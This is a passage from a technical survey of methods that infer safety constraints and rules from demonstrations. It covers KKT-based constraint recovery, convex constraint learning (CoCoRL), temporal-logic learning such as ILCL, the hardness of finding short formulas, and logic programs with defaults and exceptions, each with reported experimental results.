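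*DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses constraint recovery as one component of a system that turns written commands into robot arm movements. The system first learns the objective from demonstrations that no obstacle affects, then learns the constraint from demonstrations that an obstacle does affect. In simulation, with 50 runs per task, the arm completed between 60% and 94% of runs depending on the task, and at most 10% failed because of collisions. These figures also depend on the planning done by the system's language model, so they are weak evidence of how accurately the system recovered its constraints.

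### Using the conditions for an optimum

Sampling refused paths takes time, and for a system with complicated motion the samples may miss the most informative paths. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* avoids sampling by using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, equations that a trajectory must satisfy if no small change to it would be both allowed and better. Since the learner already has the trajectory, it can solve these equations for the constraint.

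Let R be the expert's total reward and xₜ the state at time t. For each time there is a multiplier λₜ, which measures how much reward the expert would gain if the rule were slightly looser at that point. For a rule with a single inequality, the conditions are

g(xₜ, θ) ≤ 0 for every t

λₜ ≥ 0 for every t

λₜ g(xₜ, θ) = 0 for every t

∇R = Σₜ λₜ ∇g(xₜ, θ) + terms for the known constraints

The third condition means that a multiplier can be positive only where the trajectory touches the edge of the forbidden region. The fourth means that wherever moving in some direction would increase the expert's reward, a constraint must block that direction.

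In the cruise-control example from the first section, suppose the driver can choose any speed v, the reward is v, and the rule is an upper limit θ, so that g = v − θ. The driver chooses 100 km/h. Reward and g both rise by 1 for each extra km/h, so the fourth condition gives λ = 1. The third condition then requires 100 − θ = 0, so the limit is 100. If the reward instead peaked at 100, the driver would gain nothing by going faster, so λ would be 0 and the limit could be 100 or anything above it.

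For boxes, and for other shapes whose faces can shift but not turn, the conditions become a mixed-integer program that returns θ. For many other shapes, the equations multiply unknown parameters by unknown multipliers, so the paper relaxes the problem. The relaxed version can't return θ, but it still correctly labels states "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". From two demonstrations, it classified every state around an elliptical region of glassware, taking 0.07 seconds per query.

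### Locally and globally optimal experts

The KKT conditions require the expert's trajectory to be only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. The sampling method requires global optimality, meaning that no permitted trajectory is better, or at least not by more than a known margin. If a walker follows the left shore of a lake without knowing that the right shore is shorter, a learner that assumes global optimality will conclude that something on the right shore is forbidden. A learner that assumes only local optimality compares the walk with slight variations of it, so it concludes only that the walker can't cut across the water.

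Assuming local rather than global optimality supports fewer conclusions. The paper proves that, given every refused path, a learner that can identify an unsafe state from locally optimal demonstrations could also identify it from globally optimal ones. In one of its examples, two demonstrations bend around a box-shaped obstacle. A learner that assumes global optimality can prove that part of the box is forbidden. A learner that assumes only local optimality cannot prove that any area is forbidden, because an infinitely thin wall touching the middle point of each path would also prevent small improvements, and such a wall counts as a box with no height.

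In practice the KKT method often learned more, because no sampler finds every refused path. The paper compares it with the 2019 sampling method on a robot bartender whose rule had 15 unknown limits, including the edges of the bar and cabinet, the tilt of the glass and the space around the customer. From five imperfect human demonstrations, the KKT method classified all the safe and unsafe states correctly after 17 seconds of solving. The sampling method learned the tilt limits fairly well but did not learn that the bar top and the cabinet were forbidden. That method had to check 18 points along the arm for every state of every refused path, so it could use only a limited number of paths.

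In a quadrotor problem with 23 unknown limits and six demonstrations, solving took 19 seconds. The sampling method matched the KKT method on some of the simpler limits, such as those on rotation speed, but had difficulty with the buildings. It had the advantage of being given the exact reward, while the KKT method was given only a range for each reward weight.

That range can matter more than the number of unknown weights. In a two-dimensional test, the learner recovered the whole constraint even though the reward had 20 unknown weights, because all of them were positive and so every possible reward penalised long paths. With only two weights that could be positive or negative, it recovered nothing, because the expert might have wanted the longest path possible, so a detour was not evidence of an obstacle.

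The KKT method needs the equations of motion, whereas sampling needs only a simulator. The KKT method's guarantee also holds only if the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal, because no general formula relates the expert's inefficiency to the resulting error in the KKT equations. The bartender results are encouraging on this point, but they cover only one case.

### Straight boundaries

An even narrower class contains only linear inequalities, cᵀx ≤ d, each forbidding everything on one side of a straight boundary. In *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, Papadimitriou and Li (2023) studied this class for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic objectives. If the learner knows which demonstrated states lie on a boundary, it can recover that boundary by solving a few linear equations. In a plane, two distinct points on the boundary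 determine it.

Usually the learner doesn't know which states touch a boundary, so it searches for the c, d and λ that come closest to satisfying the third and fourth KKT conditions, subject to the first two. The search alternates between two least-squares problems, first holding the boundary fixed and improving the multipliers, then the reverse. This avoids the 0-or-1 switches, but it can settle on a solution that isn't the best. If the number of boundaries is unknown, the algorithm adds one at a time until another barely reduces the mismatch.

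In simulations with two straight boundaries and ten demonstrations, the newer algorithm recovered most of the permitted region, while the 2020 KKT method certified only rectangular areas around the trajectories. Both wrongly marked a similar share of the forbidden region as safe. But Papadimitriou and Li queried the KKT method at only ten points, and more queries might have certified more of the region. Unlike the KKT method, the newer algorithm returns one best estimate with no guarantee about any state, and in one run with a single noisy demonstration it put a boundary in the wrong place.

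Linear inequalities that must all hold at once always leave a convex permitted region, meaning that any point between two permitted points is also permitted. Demonstration A alone shows that such inequalities cannot describe the permitted locations on the small grid, because (2,2) is forbidden but lies halfway between (2,1) and (2,3), which are both permitted.

### Mixing safe behaviour when rewards are unknown

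The assumption that the safe set is convex is more plausible for policies than for places. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* uses this assumption in Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which doesn't require the experts' reward functions.

CoCoRL describes each state and action by a list of d known features, f(s, a), which might record whether a car is speeding or too close to the car in front. The feature expectations of a policy are its average discounted totals of these features:

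f(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The method assumes that every cost is linear in the features, cⱼ(s, a) = φⱼ · f(s, a), with unknown weights φⱼ and an unknown threshold εⱼ. The average total cost of a policy is then Jⱼ(π) = φⱼ · f(π), and the policy is safe if Jⱼ(π) ≤ εⱼ for every j.

Suppose the learner has safe demonstrations from policies π₁ to πₖ. The convex hull of their feature expectations is the set of all weighted averages Σᵢ wᵢ f(πᵢ), where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. Any policy π whose feature expectations lie in the hull is safe, because

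Jⱼ(π) = φⱼ · Σᵢ wᵢ f(πᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢ Jⱼ(πᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ εⱼ = εⱼ

The proof doesn't rely on a reward, so the experts can pursue different goals, even badly, as long as they are safe. The learner can then search the hull for the best policy under a new reward.

For example, suppose one driver speeds 20% of the time and never tailgates, a second tailgates 20% of the time and never speeds, and a third does neither. A policy that does each 10% of the time is halfway between the first two drivers, so it is safe. A policy that does each 15% of the time is outside the hull. A rule that capped each offence at 20% would allow it, but a rule that capped the two together at 20% would not. All three drivers obey both rules, so CoCoRL has to reject the policy. The paper proves that this caution is unavoidable, because for any policy outside the hull, some set of linear costs fits every demonstration and forbids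 that policy.

Without the third driver, CoCoRL would also reject a policy that neither speeds nor tailgates, because the method does not assume that speeding or tailgating is bad.

The choice of features can also make the guarantee false. Suppose the features are a robot's average column and row on the small grid. For trip A, the detours through column 1 and column 3 have average positions on either side of (2,2), and the forbidden straight path has an average position of exactly (2,2), so it lies in the hull of two safe detours. The proof doesn't apply because cost is not linear in position here. If the features are instead the number of visits to each cell, cost is always linear in them and the straight path is outside the hull. But every policy that enters a cell no expert visited is also outside the hull, so the learner can infer no more about those cells than it could with a list of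 states.

In an appendix, the learner can also recover some evidence of prohibition if each expert is optimal for an unknown linear reward. Suppose average speed is the only feature, and two drivers under the same rules drive at 60 and 100. If neither is indifferent to speed, the second must prefer going faster, since 60 was also allowed. That driver would have liked speeds above 100 even more, so they must be forbidden. The same reasoning implies that speeds below 60 are forbidden, even though the first driver may just like driving at 60, because a linear reward can't represent a preference for a speed in the middle.

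### What the caution costs

The first experiments used 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and limits on how often an agent could visit ten other cells. Over 100 random runs, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and the policies' reward approached that of the best safe policy with more demonstrations. Three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which represent the prohibition as a penalty in the reward, all produced unsafe policies.

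A penalty can fail to enforce a rule even in a world with one state and two actions. If the rule allows each action at most half the time, the only safe policy is to choose between them with equal probability. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must value both actions equally, so always taking the same action is also optimal, even though it breaks the rule.

The second set of experiments used simulated cars at a four-way intersection. CoCoRL learned only from cars that turned left or right, and still produced safe policies for driving straight on. The penalty methods mostly avoided crashes, which also reduced reward, but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances. The constraints allowed speeding in up to 20% of time-steps and collisions in up to 5%, so a policy that counts as safe can still crash on a particular trip.

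CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. With fewer, the hull was small and the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it. When that happened, the car stopped before the intersection and stayed there. The researchers had already made the problem easier by giving the constraint learner only four features, all of them indicators of bad events. Adding harmless features such as heading would have required more demonstrations, and more varied ones, to show that those features were harmless.

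The theory also calls for a lot of data. Assuming linear rewards and perfectly optimal experts, the paper gives a formula for how many demonstrations are enough for the hull to contain the best safe policy for a new task with a chosen probability. For a safe set with 16 corners and a probability of 95%, about 1,840 demonstrations are enough. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of features, so a designer who adds features to describe the rule more faithfully may need many more demonstrations before the learner permits anything useful.

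## Can a learner recover rules about order and time?

Every rule class so far applies to single states, or to totals over states, regardless of their order. But some rules depend on order. A robot at a crossing may have to wait until the light turns green, after which the same movement is safe. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses a simple test case in which an agent moves among coloured regions and must avoid blue until it has reached green.

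No cost function on single states and actions can express this rule. Suppose a neutral cell lies between a blue cell and a green cell, and the agent starts in the neutral cell. The agent obeys the rule if it visits green, comes back, visits blue and comes back, but breaks it if it makes the same two trips in the opposite order. Both trajectories contain the same states and actions the same number of times, so without discounting, every such cost function gives them the same total. Any threshold therefore allows both or forbids both. The feature totals used by CoCoRL have the same limitation unless a feature records the past.

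The learner lacks memory. If the state recorded whether the agent had reached green, being in blue before reaching green would be an ordinary forbidden state. But a designer who knows to record that already knows most of the rule. Temporal logic lets the learner search for what it needs to remember.

### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about order and time. Its standard form is linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers use to specify how hardware and software must behave. Cho and colleagues use a version for recordings of finite length. Its basic statements compare one number in the state with a threshold, such as d_B > 0.25, where d_B is the distance to the nearest blue region. Operators then combine these statements:

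- □φ ("always φ") means that φ holds at every step from now on.
- ◇φ ("eventually φ") means that φ holds at some step from now on.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") means that ψ holds at some step from now on, and φ holds at every step before it.

The language also has "and" (written ∧), "or", "not", "next" and "release", a relative of "until". With d_R and d_G for the distances to red and green, the full rule in the first test is

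□(d_R > 0.2) ∧ (d_B > 0.25 U d_G < 0.08)

Under this rule, the agent must always stay more than 0.2 from red, and more than 0.25 from blue until it comes within 0.08 of green. "Until" requires the agent to reach green eventually, so an agent that avoids blue forever but never reaches green breaks the rule. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) also defines a "weak until" without that requirement.

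A formula by itself gives only a yes or a no. To measure how clearly a trajectory obeys or breaks it, researchers use a robustness score ρ, which is positive if the trajectory obeys the formula and negative if it doesn't. In the usual definition, the score of d_B > 0.25 is d_B − 0.25, and the score of d_G < 0.08 is 0.08 − d_G. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "always" takes the lowest over time and "eventually" takes the highest. For "until", the score is

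ρ(φ U ψ) = max over t of min( ρ(ψ) at t, the lowest ρ(φ) before t )

Here is a short trajectory for the rule about blue and green:

| Step | Distance to blue | Distance to green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The agent reaches green at step 2 by a margin of 0.03. Before that, its closest approach to blue left a margin of 0.10. The score is the lower of these, 0.03, because no other step gives a higher value. The agent goes well inside the blue limit at step 3, but this doesn't affect the score because it has already reached green. If it had passed within 0.15 of blue at step 1, the score would have been −0.10.

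### How ILCL searches for a formula

Inverse logic-constraint learning (ILCL) alternates between two programs. The first searches for a formula that every demonstration obeys and that rules out as many of the second program's trajectories as possible. The second learns a policy that maximizes reward while obeying the latest formula. ILCL then adds the new policy's trajectories to the earlier ones and runs the first program again. These trajectories provide the examples of bad behaviour that the expert never gives.

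The first program treats each formula as a tree, with comparisons at the tips and operators at the branching points. It scores a formula φ by its fitness:

F(φ) = the share of the policy learner's trajectories that break φ, or 0 if any demonstration breaks φ

A genetic algorithm searches for trees with high fitness. A state with κ numbers allows 2κ comparisons, since each number can be above or below a threshold. The program puts each comparison under "next", "eventually" or "always", and each pair of comparisons under "until" or "release". This makes 6κ + 8κ² simple trees, or 860 for the ten numbers in the navigation state, though Cho and colleagues save time by using only some of the numbers. They also add larger random trees. An optimiser chooses the thresholds for each tree, and the best trees become parents. The program makes new trees by swapping branches between two parents, replacing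 or deleting part of one, or inserting an operator.

Fitness alone would favour elaborate formulas that exclude everything except the demonstrations. The program therefore subtracts a penalty for size before it chooses parents:

F(φ) − ζ · (average fitness of the population) · (number of nodes − 2)²

The constant ζ sets how heavily a rule's size is penalized. "Always avoid red" has two nodes, one for the operator and one for the comparison, so its penalty is zero. "Avoid blue until green" has three nodes, which makes the squared term 1. The full rule has six nodes, which makes it 16. The learner keeps the extra parts only if they exclude enough additional trajectories to offset the larger penalty.

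A weakness of this scoring is that the program gets credit for excluding any of the policy learner's trajectories, including those that the true rule allows. In their earlier work, by contrast, Chou and colleagues counted a path as evidence only if it was better than the expert's. In ILCL, only the size penalty and the requirement to accept every demonstration keep the formula from becoming too strict.

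The policy learner has the memory problem described above, because it normally chooses each action from the current state alone. ILCL solves this by converting the formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur. For "avoid blue until green", three states are enough: still waiting for green, green reached, and blue entered too early. The policy learner receives both the automaton's state and the agent's own, so it can treat blue differently before and after green.

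The formula can still be checked only at the end of a trajectory, so ILCL gives each trajectory a cost that combines a yes-or-no violation with the size of any negative robustness score, and spreads this cost evenly over its steps. A standard method for constrained reinforcement learning then weighs the cost against the reward. The two programs often fail to settle on a single answer within the available rounds. ILCL returns the formula whose policy comes closest to the expert's actions.

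### Results on four tasks

Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on four simulated tasks. After ILCL learned a formula, they trained new policies to obey it in environments that differed from those in the demonstrations. In a separate check, they took 1,000 trajectories that obeyed an example of a learned formula and counted how many broke the true rule. The last column of the table gives the results of that check.

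| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | New environments | Broke the true rule while obeying the learned one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until green | 20 | Larger area, different regions | 1.3% |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | Larger area, different regions | 18.5% |
| Wiping | Press firmly between two points and don't touch the surface elsewhere | 100 | Wavy surfaces | 0% |
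| Peg in a shallow hole | Keep the peg touching the hole once it tilts far enough, and touching the gripper's jaw until fully inserted | 100 | Holes tilted by 45° or 90°, instead of at most 10° | 11.2% |

Three of the five baselines inferred costs on single states and actions, and the other two were imitation methods that divide behaviour into phases. In the training environments, ILCL broke the true rule least often on every task. Its violation rate on the first navigation task was at most 32.5%, which Cho and colleagues report as 50.4% below the best baseline's. In the new environments, every baseline broke the rule in more than 85.9% of trajectories, except for one imitation method on the wiping task, where the robot often got stuck at the starting point and so had little opportunity to break the rule.

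The comparison shows that the rule class matters, but it is less informative about ILCL's search. Three of the five baselines could not have represented a rule like "avoid blue until green" however much data they had, and none of the five searched for temporal formulas. All the methods also received the features that the true rule uses. In the navigation tasks, for example, the state included the distances to the nearest red, green and blue regions. ILCL had to learn how the rule used these distances, but it did not have to discover that colour mattered.

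ILCL's worst result in the new environments was on the peg task, where 63.3% of trajectories broke the true rule. Most violations were small, but a single bad step made the whole trajectory count as a violation. Cho and colleagues also attribute the result to the policy learner, which treats the formula as a soft constraint and allows some violations in return for reward. The 11.2% in the table supports this explanation because it excludes trajectories that broke the learned formula. That figure comes from an example formula rather than an average over all runs, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, it suggests that a learner can recover a temporal rule fairly well and then fail to follow it.

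On the second navigation task, the formula itself was wrong. With r, g and b for reaching red, green and blue, the true and learned formulas were

true: ◇(r ∧ ◇(g ∧ ◇b))

learned: (◇b U g) U r

Until the agent reaches red, the learned formula requires that a visit to green still lies ahead, and that a visit to blue lies ahead until the agent reaches green. This usually produces the right order. However, an agent that starts in red satisfies the outer "until" immediately and never has to visit green or blue. An agent that passes through green, enters red on the very next step and later visits blue also obeys the formula, despite visiting green and red in the wrong order. Of the trajectories that obeyed the learned formula, 18.5% broke the true rule. The learned thresholds were all within 0.001 of the true ones, so a person who checked only those numbers would have found almost nothing wrong.

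The learned formula for the first navigation task also differed in structure from the true one but was nearly equivalent. Its thresholds kept the agent slightly further from red and blue than necessary (0.205 instead of 0.2, and 0.267 instead of 0.25). Cho and colleagues also tried the peg formula on a real robot arm, which inserted pegs into holes tilted at −25°, 60° and 90° after four hours of practice on each. They did not report violation rates for this demonstration.

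### Why safe examples favour "anything goes"

ILCL needs the policy learner's trajectories because demonstrations of safe behaviour can't rule out the formula "true", which every trajectory satisfies. "True" is also the shortest formula, so a learner that looks for the shortest rule that fits the demonstrations will conclude that nothing is prohibited. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of methods for learning LTL formulas, calls learning from positive examples alone an inherently ill-posed problem.

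A learner could instead prefer the strictest formula, but that formula permits only the exact trajectories in the recordings. Similarly, with lists of states, Scobee and Sastry's likelihood was highest when the list forbade everything the experts had not done.

Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, combine the two preferences. The designer sets a maximum size n, and the learner looks for a formula that meets three conditions:

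1. Every demonstration satisfies it.
2. Its size is at most n.
3. No other formula that meets the first two conditions permits a strictly smaller set of trajectories.

One of their algorithms generates its own negative examples. These are trajectories outside the recordings that the next candidate formula must reject, unless no formula of the permitted size can. A second algorithm also encodes part of the comparison between formulas as a logic problem for a standard solver, and was about three times as fast on average.

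The size limit prevents the learner from memorising the recordings, but the answer depends on the limit. A small n may leave room for only part of the rule, while a large n may let the learner forbid harmless behaviour that happened not to occur. Even for a fixed n, there can be several answers. If every demonstration reaches green and avoids red, then "eventually reach green" and "never touch red" both fit, and neither is stricter than the other. Roy and colleagues' algorithm returns one tightest formula, and they leave open the problem of finding all of them. They also cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no learner can be sure of identifying every such formula exactly from any number of positive examples.

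### What a stronger assumption about the expert adds

Roy and colleagues make no assumption about the objective of the system they observe. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) treat an expert's detour as evidence of a rule, as in earlier sections. They learn the structure of the formula, the shapes of the regions it refers to and, in some cases, the expert's objective.

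The learner begins with the smallest formulas and proposes one that fits the demonstrations. A planner then looks for a trajectory that obeys the proposed formula and scores better than the expert's by more than a known margin for human inefficiency. If it finds one, the proposed formula must be wrong. The better trajectory becomes a negative example, and the learner proposes another formula. When no formula of the current size is left, the learner allows one more node. A formula that permits everything fails this test as soon as a demonstration includes a detour longer than the margin.

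This procedure returns the shortest consistent formula if the true rule is in the class, each demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions for its sequence of regions, and the planner always finds a better trajectory when one exists. The planner for complicated systems did not meet the last condition, although it worked well in the experiments.

The paper also compares what a learner can infer under assumptions of different strength. The weakest is feasibility, under which the expert obeys the rule but may choose any sequence of regions, however wasteful. The strongest is global optimality, which the sampling method also required. Between them is spec-optimality, which roughly means that the expert never goes out of the way to enter or avoid a region unless the formula requires it. The learner can check this condition for one such choice at a time, or for μ choices together. If Φ is the consistent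 set of formulas under each assumption, the theorem states that

Φ(global optimality) ⊆ Φ(spec-optimality for μ + 1) ⊆ Φ(spec-optimality for μ) ⊆ Φ(feasibility)

A globally optimal trajectory is also spec-optimal for every μ, and every spec-optimal trajectory is feasible. Each stronger assumption therefore adds conditions that a formula has to meet, which can't make more formulas fit.

Suppose an expert makes a detour through regions 1 and 2. If the learner assumes only feasibility, "visit both", "visit either" and "no visit required" all fit. Assuming spec-optimality rules out the last two, because the expert would have skipped any region it didn't have to visit. But if visiting region 1 first is also the shortest way to visit both, the learner can't tell whether that order was required, even by assuming global optimality. A stronger assumption may therefore fail to narrow the set of rules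 that fit. And if the expert is less efficient than the learner assumes, the narrower set may exclude the true rule.

In an experiment with a simulated robot, a learner missed part of a required order until it saw a second demonstration. The robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From the first demonstration, the learner recovered the obstacles and the requirement to visit the mug before the coffee machine. It missed the requirement to visit the coffee machine before the goal, because dropping that requirement would not have allowed a better trajectory. In the second demonstration, on a different floor plan, the expert had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. The learner first proposed a formula that let the robot visit the three places in any order. The planner then found a better trajectory that obeyed this formula,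 and the learner's next formula was the true one. Repeating the first demonstration would not have helped, because the learner could detect the order only when following it made the expert's trajectory worse.

In another test, a seven-jointed arm had to press a button on a tap, pick up a cup and deliver it, keeping the cup within certain angles once it was in the gripper. The learner was given two human demonstrations, which could score up to 70% worse than the best possible. It proposed three formulas, each stricter than the last, and the third was correct. The learner also ignored an irrelevant region that both demonstrations passed through, because passing through it had not made either trajectory worse.

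A third test used a quadrotor that had to visit three regions and avoid a building. The learner swapped the labels of the building and one of the regions when given a single demonstration, but it recovered the correct structure from two or more.

Chou and colleagues compared their optimality-based method with TeLEx, an existing program that adjusts a formula's thresholds until the demonstrations only just satisfy it. In the two-dimensional test problem, the expert made a detour to visit a box. Both methods were given the rule "eventually enter the box" and had to find where the box was. TeLEx gave different answers on different runs, all of them tight fits. The optimality-based method recovered the box exactly, because only the true box explained the length of the detour. This was a toy problem with an efficient expert, so it favoured the method that assumes efficiency.

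The designers also helped the learner by choosing which operators its language included. In the coffee and arm experiments, Chou and colleagues added an operator for "not this until that", which expresses an ordering in a single node. For the arm, they added another for "this must hold after that". The learner returns the shortest formula, so adding an operator can change its answer even when the language could already express the same rules.

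### What recordings can't settle

Even with examples of violations, a learner could not identify every rule with certainty in many temporal languages. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) studies when a finite set of labelled examples fits one formula in a language and no formula with a different meaning. If the examples are finite recordings, every language that contains "until" has at least one formula with no such set. The same is true of every language that contains "and", "or" and at least one temporal operator.

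Recordings of finite length cannot distinguish a permanent prohibition from one with a long enough time limit. If the longest recording has 1,000 steps, "never enter blue" and "do not enter blue in the first 1,000 steps" agree on every example. A longer recording could separate these two rules, but not "never" from an even longer limit. The learner prefers short formulas, so it normally chooses "never", which seems sensible for a safety rule. But if the limit is real, for example because a surface is hot for only the first hour, the learner will forbid too much.

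One remedy, proposed by ten Cate and colleagues, is to give the learner patterns instead of individual recordings. An example might be "any number of steps without blue", which covers recordings of every length. They prove that finitely many such patterns can single out any formula in a language that has "and", "or" and a strict form of "eventually", but no negation. However, someone who can label a whole pattern as safe or unsafe already knows a good deal about the rule.

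Another option is to limit the language in advance. *Adaptive Teaching of Temporal Logic Formulas to Learners with Preferences* (Xu, Chen and Topcu, 2020) gives an example with 15 candidate rules, each requiring one of three symbols to appear within a limit of zero to four steps. One good and one bad demonstration, each four steps long, are enough to identify a particular rule. The paper's language leaves out "until", partly because it can be hard to interpret (a later section covers how well people read such formulas).

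### How hard it is to find a short formula

Many of these methods look for short formulas, and finding the shortest can take a very long time. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, study the problem of separating good from bad examples with a formula of limited size. They leave out "until" and "not". With a fixed alphabet of events, the problem is NP-complete for any language that contains one of these combinations:

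- "next" with "and"
- "next" with "or"
- "eventually" with "and"
- "always" with "or"

Every known algorithm for an NP-complete problem can take exponential time on the worst inputs, and a fast one exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Two or three kinds of event are enough to make the problem this hard. Languages with none of the four combinations have fast algorithms but can express very little.

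The simplest algorithm tries every formula up to size k, and Mascle and colleagues bound the number of candidates by (4a + 20)ᵏ, where a is the number of kinds of event. With three kinds, the bound is about 34 million for size 5 and about 10¹⁵ for size 10. Accepting a slightly longer formula sometimes helps. In the language with only "next" and "and", a fast algorithm can find a formula at most three times as long as the shortest. (The 2021 conference version of the paper claimed that a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples was the best possible, and the current version corrects this.)

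Bordais and colleagues extend the hardness result to languages with "until". These results concern the worst case, and real problems may be easier. The methods above still involve a choice between speed and guarantees. ILCL's genetic search can handle large formulas but may miss the shortest one. Chou and colleagues search more thoroughly, but each of the three proposals for the arm took 30 minutes to compute.

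A designer can also make the search easier by narrowing the rule class. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) divides the methods used in robotics into those that search for a whole formula and those that only fit the numbers in a fixed template. A template such as "stay more than x from blue until within y of green" leaves two numbers to learn, but the designer must already know the order of events. A less drastic option is to limit the number of operators, such as "and" and "until", that join two statements. Bordais and colleagues prove that learning LTL formulas takes only polynomial time once that number is fixed. The first navigation rule needs two such operators, so a learner limited to one could find the part about red or the part about blue and green, but not both.

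## Can a learner recover rules that have exceptions?

A driver must not cross on red unless a police officer waves the car through. To recover this rule, a learner must find both the general prohibition and its exceptions. The learner needs no memory, because the rule doesn't depend on the order of events.

A list of forbidden states can represent a traffic rule with an exception for when an officer waves drivers through, if each state records whether an officer is waving. But the list treats every state separately, so the learner would have to see an officer at every junction to learn the exception. A logical rule can state the exception once for all junctions.

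### Defaults and exceptions

A clause in a logic program has a conclusion on the left, conditions on the right, and the sign :- between them, which means "if". *FOLD-R++* (2021), a paper on a rule-learning program of that name, gives a standard example:

flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X)

The condition bird(X) is the default part of the clause, and not penguin(X) is the exception part. The traffic rule has the same form:

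forbidden(go) :- red, not officer

"Not" here means "there is no proof that". If the only known fact is that the light is red, it follows that the car must not go. If the car then detects an officer waving, that conclusion no longer follows. Logicians call such a rule defeasible because new information can defeat it, whereas in ordinary logic adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

If the car's camera misses the officer, the car just waits at the light. But exceptions can have exceptions of their own, and then a missed fact can be dangerous. Suppose the officer's signal doesn't count while a pedestrian is on the crossing:

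forbidden(go) :- red, not exception

exception :- officer, not pedestrian

A car that sees the officer but misses the pedestrian will now drive on.

### Searching for clauses

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning that searches for clauses like these. The designer supplies background knowledge, which defines predicates such as "the car is in front of a junction", and decides which predicates the clauses may contain. The program also receives examples. When the clauses are prohibitions, permitted moves are the positive examples and forbidden moves are the negative ones. The program looks for a short set of clauses that permits every positive example and rules out every negative one.

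*Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (2019) describes FOLD, an algorithm that looks for exceptions explicitly. For the traffic rule, it would start from "everything is forbidden" and add conditions, such as "the car is going" and "the light is red", that exclude safe moves while covering most of the forbidden ones. When no other condition helps, its rule may still cover some safe moves, which must be noise or exceptions. FOLD then swaps the roles of the forbidden and safe examples and runs again to find what the remaining safe moves have in common. If an officer was waving in all of them, it has found the exception. Repeating this swap finds exceptions to exceptions.

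*A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta, 2017) also uses this search for patterns to distinguish exceptions from noisy data. Drivers who run red lights out of impatience may have nothing in common that the predicates can express, in which case the learner records no exception.

### Rules from a puzzle and a traffic simulator

FOLD needs examples of forbidden moves, and obedient experts provide none. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, generate them with a version of the method that Scobee and Sastry used for lists. Their learner repeats four steps:

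1. It computes a policy for an agent that knows only the prohibitions found so far.
2. It finds the state-action pair that this agent would visit most often and that no demonstration contains, and adds it to the negative examples.
3. It runs ILASP, an ILP program, to find clauses that fit all the examples.
4. It works out every move that the clauses forbid, takes these moves away from the agent and adds them to the negative examples.

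The learner isn't given the reward. It assumes a reward of 1 for reaching a state where a demonstration ended, and 0 otherwise.

The first test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, an agent that ignores this rule can finish in five moves instead of seven by placing the middle disk on the smallest. No expert does this, so the learner marks the resulting arrangement as forbidden. ILASP turned such evidence into a single clause:

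:- V1 < V2; on(V1, V2)

A clause with nothing on the left means that the conditions on the right must never all hold. Larger disks have lower numbers, so this clause forbids placing any disk on a smaller one. It is the correct rule, but the designers had made it easy to find by defining "on" in advance and limiting the clauses to that predicate and three ways of comparing disks.

The second test used junctions in a traffic simulator, whose built-in drivers served as the experts. The junction with traffic lights was a grid of 25 cells with two light settings and five actions, which makes 250 combinations. The learner summarised the prohibitions in 13 clauses, nine about staying on the road and four about red lights. At a second junction, where cars had to give way to the right, it found seven clauses, including

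:- carOnTheRight; not go(zero)

When a car approaches from the right, this clause forbids everything except standing still. Another forbids driving west anywhere, which is correct only because none of the roads there run west.

Baert and colleagues then trained new agents by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and measured how often an agent broke at least one traffic rule:

| Agent | Lights, during training | Lights, after training | Priority, during training | Priority, after training |
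|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge | 32% | 3.6% | 13% | 0.43% |
| Inferred state-action pairs only | 25% | 1.1% | 9% | 0.36% |
| Induced clauses | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows how much the clauses contribute, but it is a weak baseline because without them each round forbids only one state-action pair and any moves that lead to a dead end. After the same number of rounds, these agents had far fewer prohibitions to obey. The zeros in the last row also depend on the clauses being right. An agent can't choose a forbidden move, but it can still choose a dangerous move that the clauses permit. Finding the clauses took most of the computing time, and with that time included, the agents that used them were ready no sooner than those that learned from scratch.

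In a third environment that combined both kinds of junction, agents with both sets of clauses broke no rules. Agents with only the priority clauses, which don't mention red lights, broke a rule in 0.4% of runs during training and in none afterwards. These agents also received a penalty of 10 for every violation, so they could have learned about red lights by trial and error.

### When the exception is missing

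*Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (Baert, 2025), a thesis that reprints the study, describes an error that comes from incomplete demonstrations. If the light is green whenever a car arrives, no recording shows a car waiting at a red light. The learner may then conclude that a car must never be in front of a red light.

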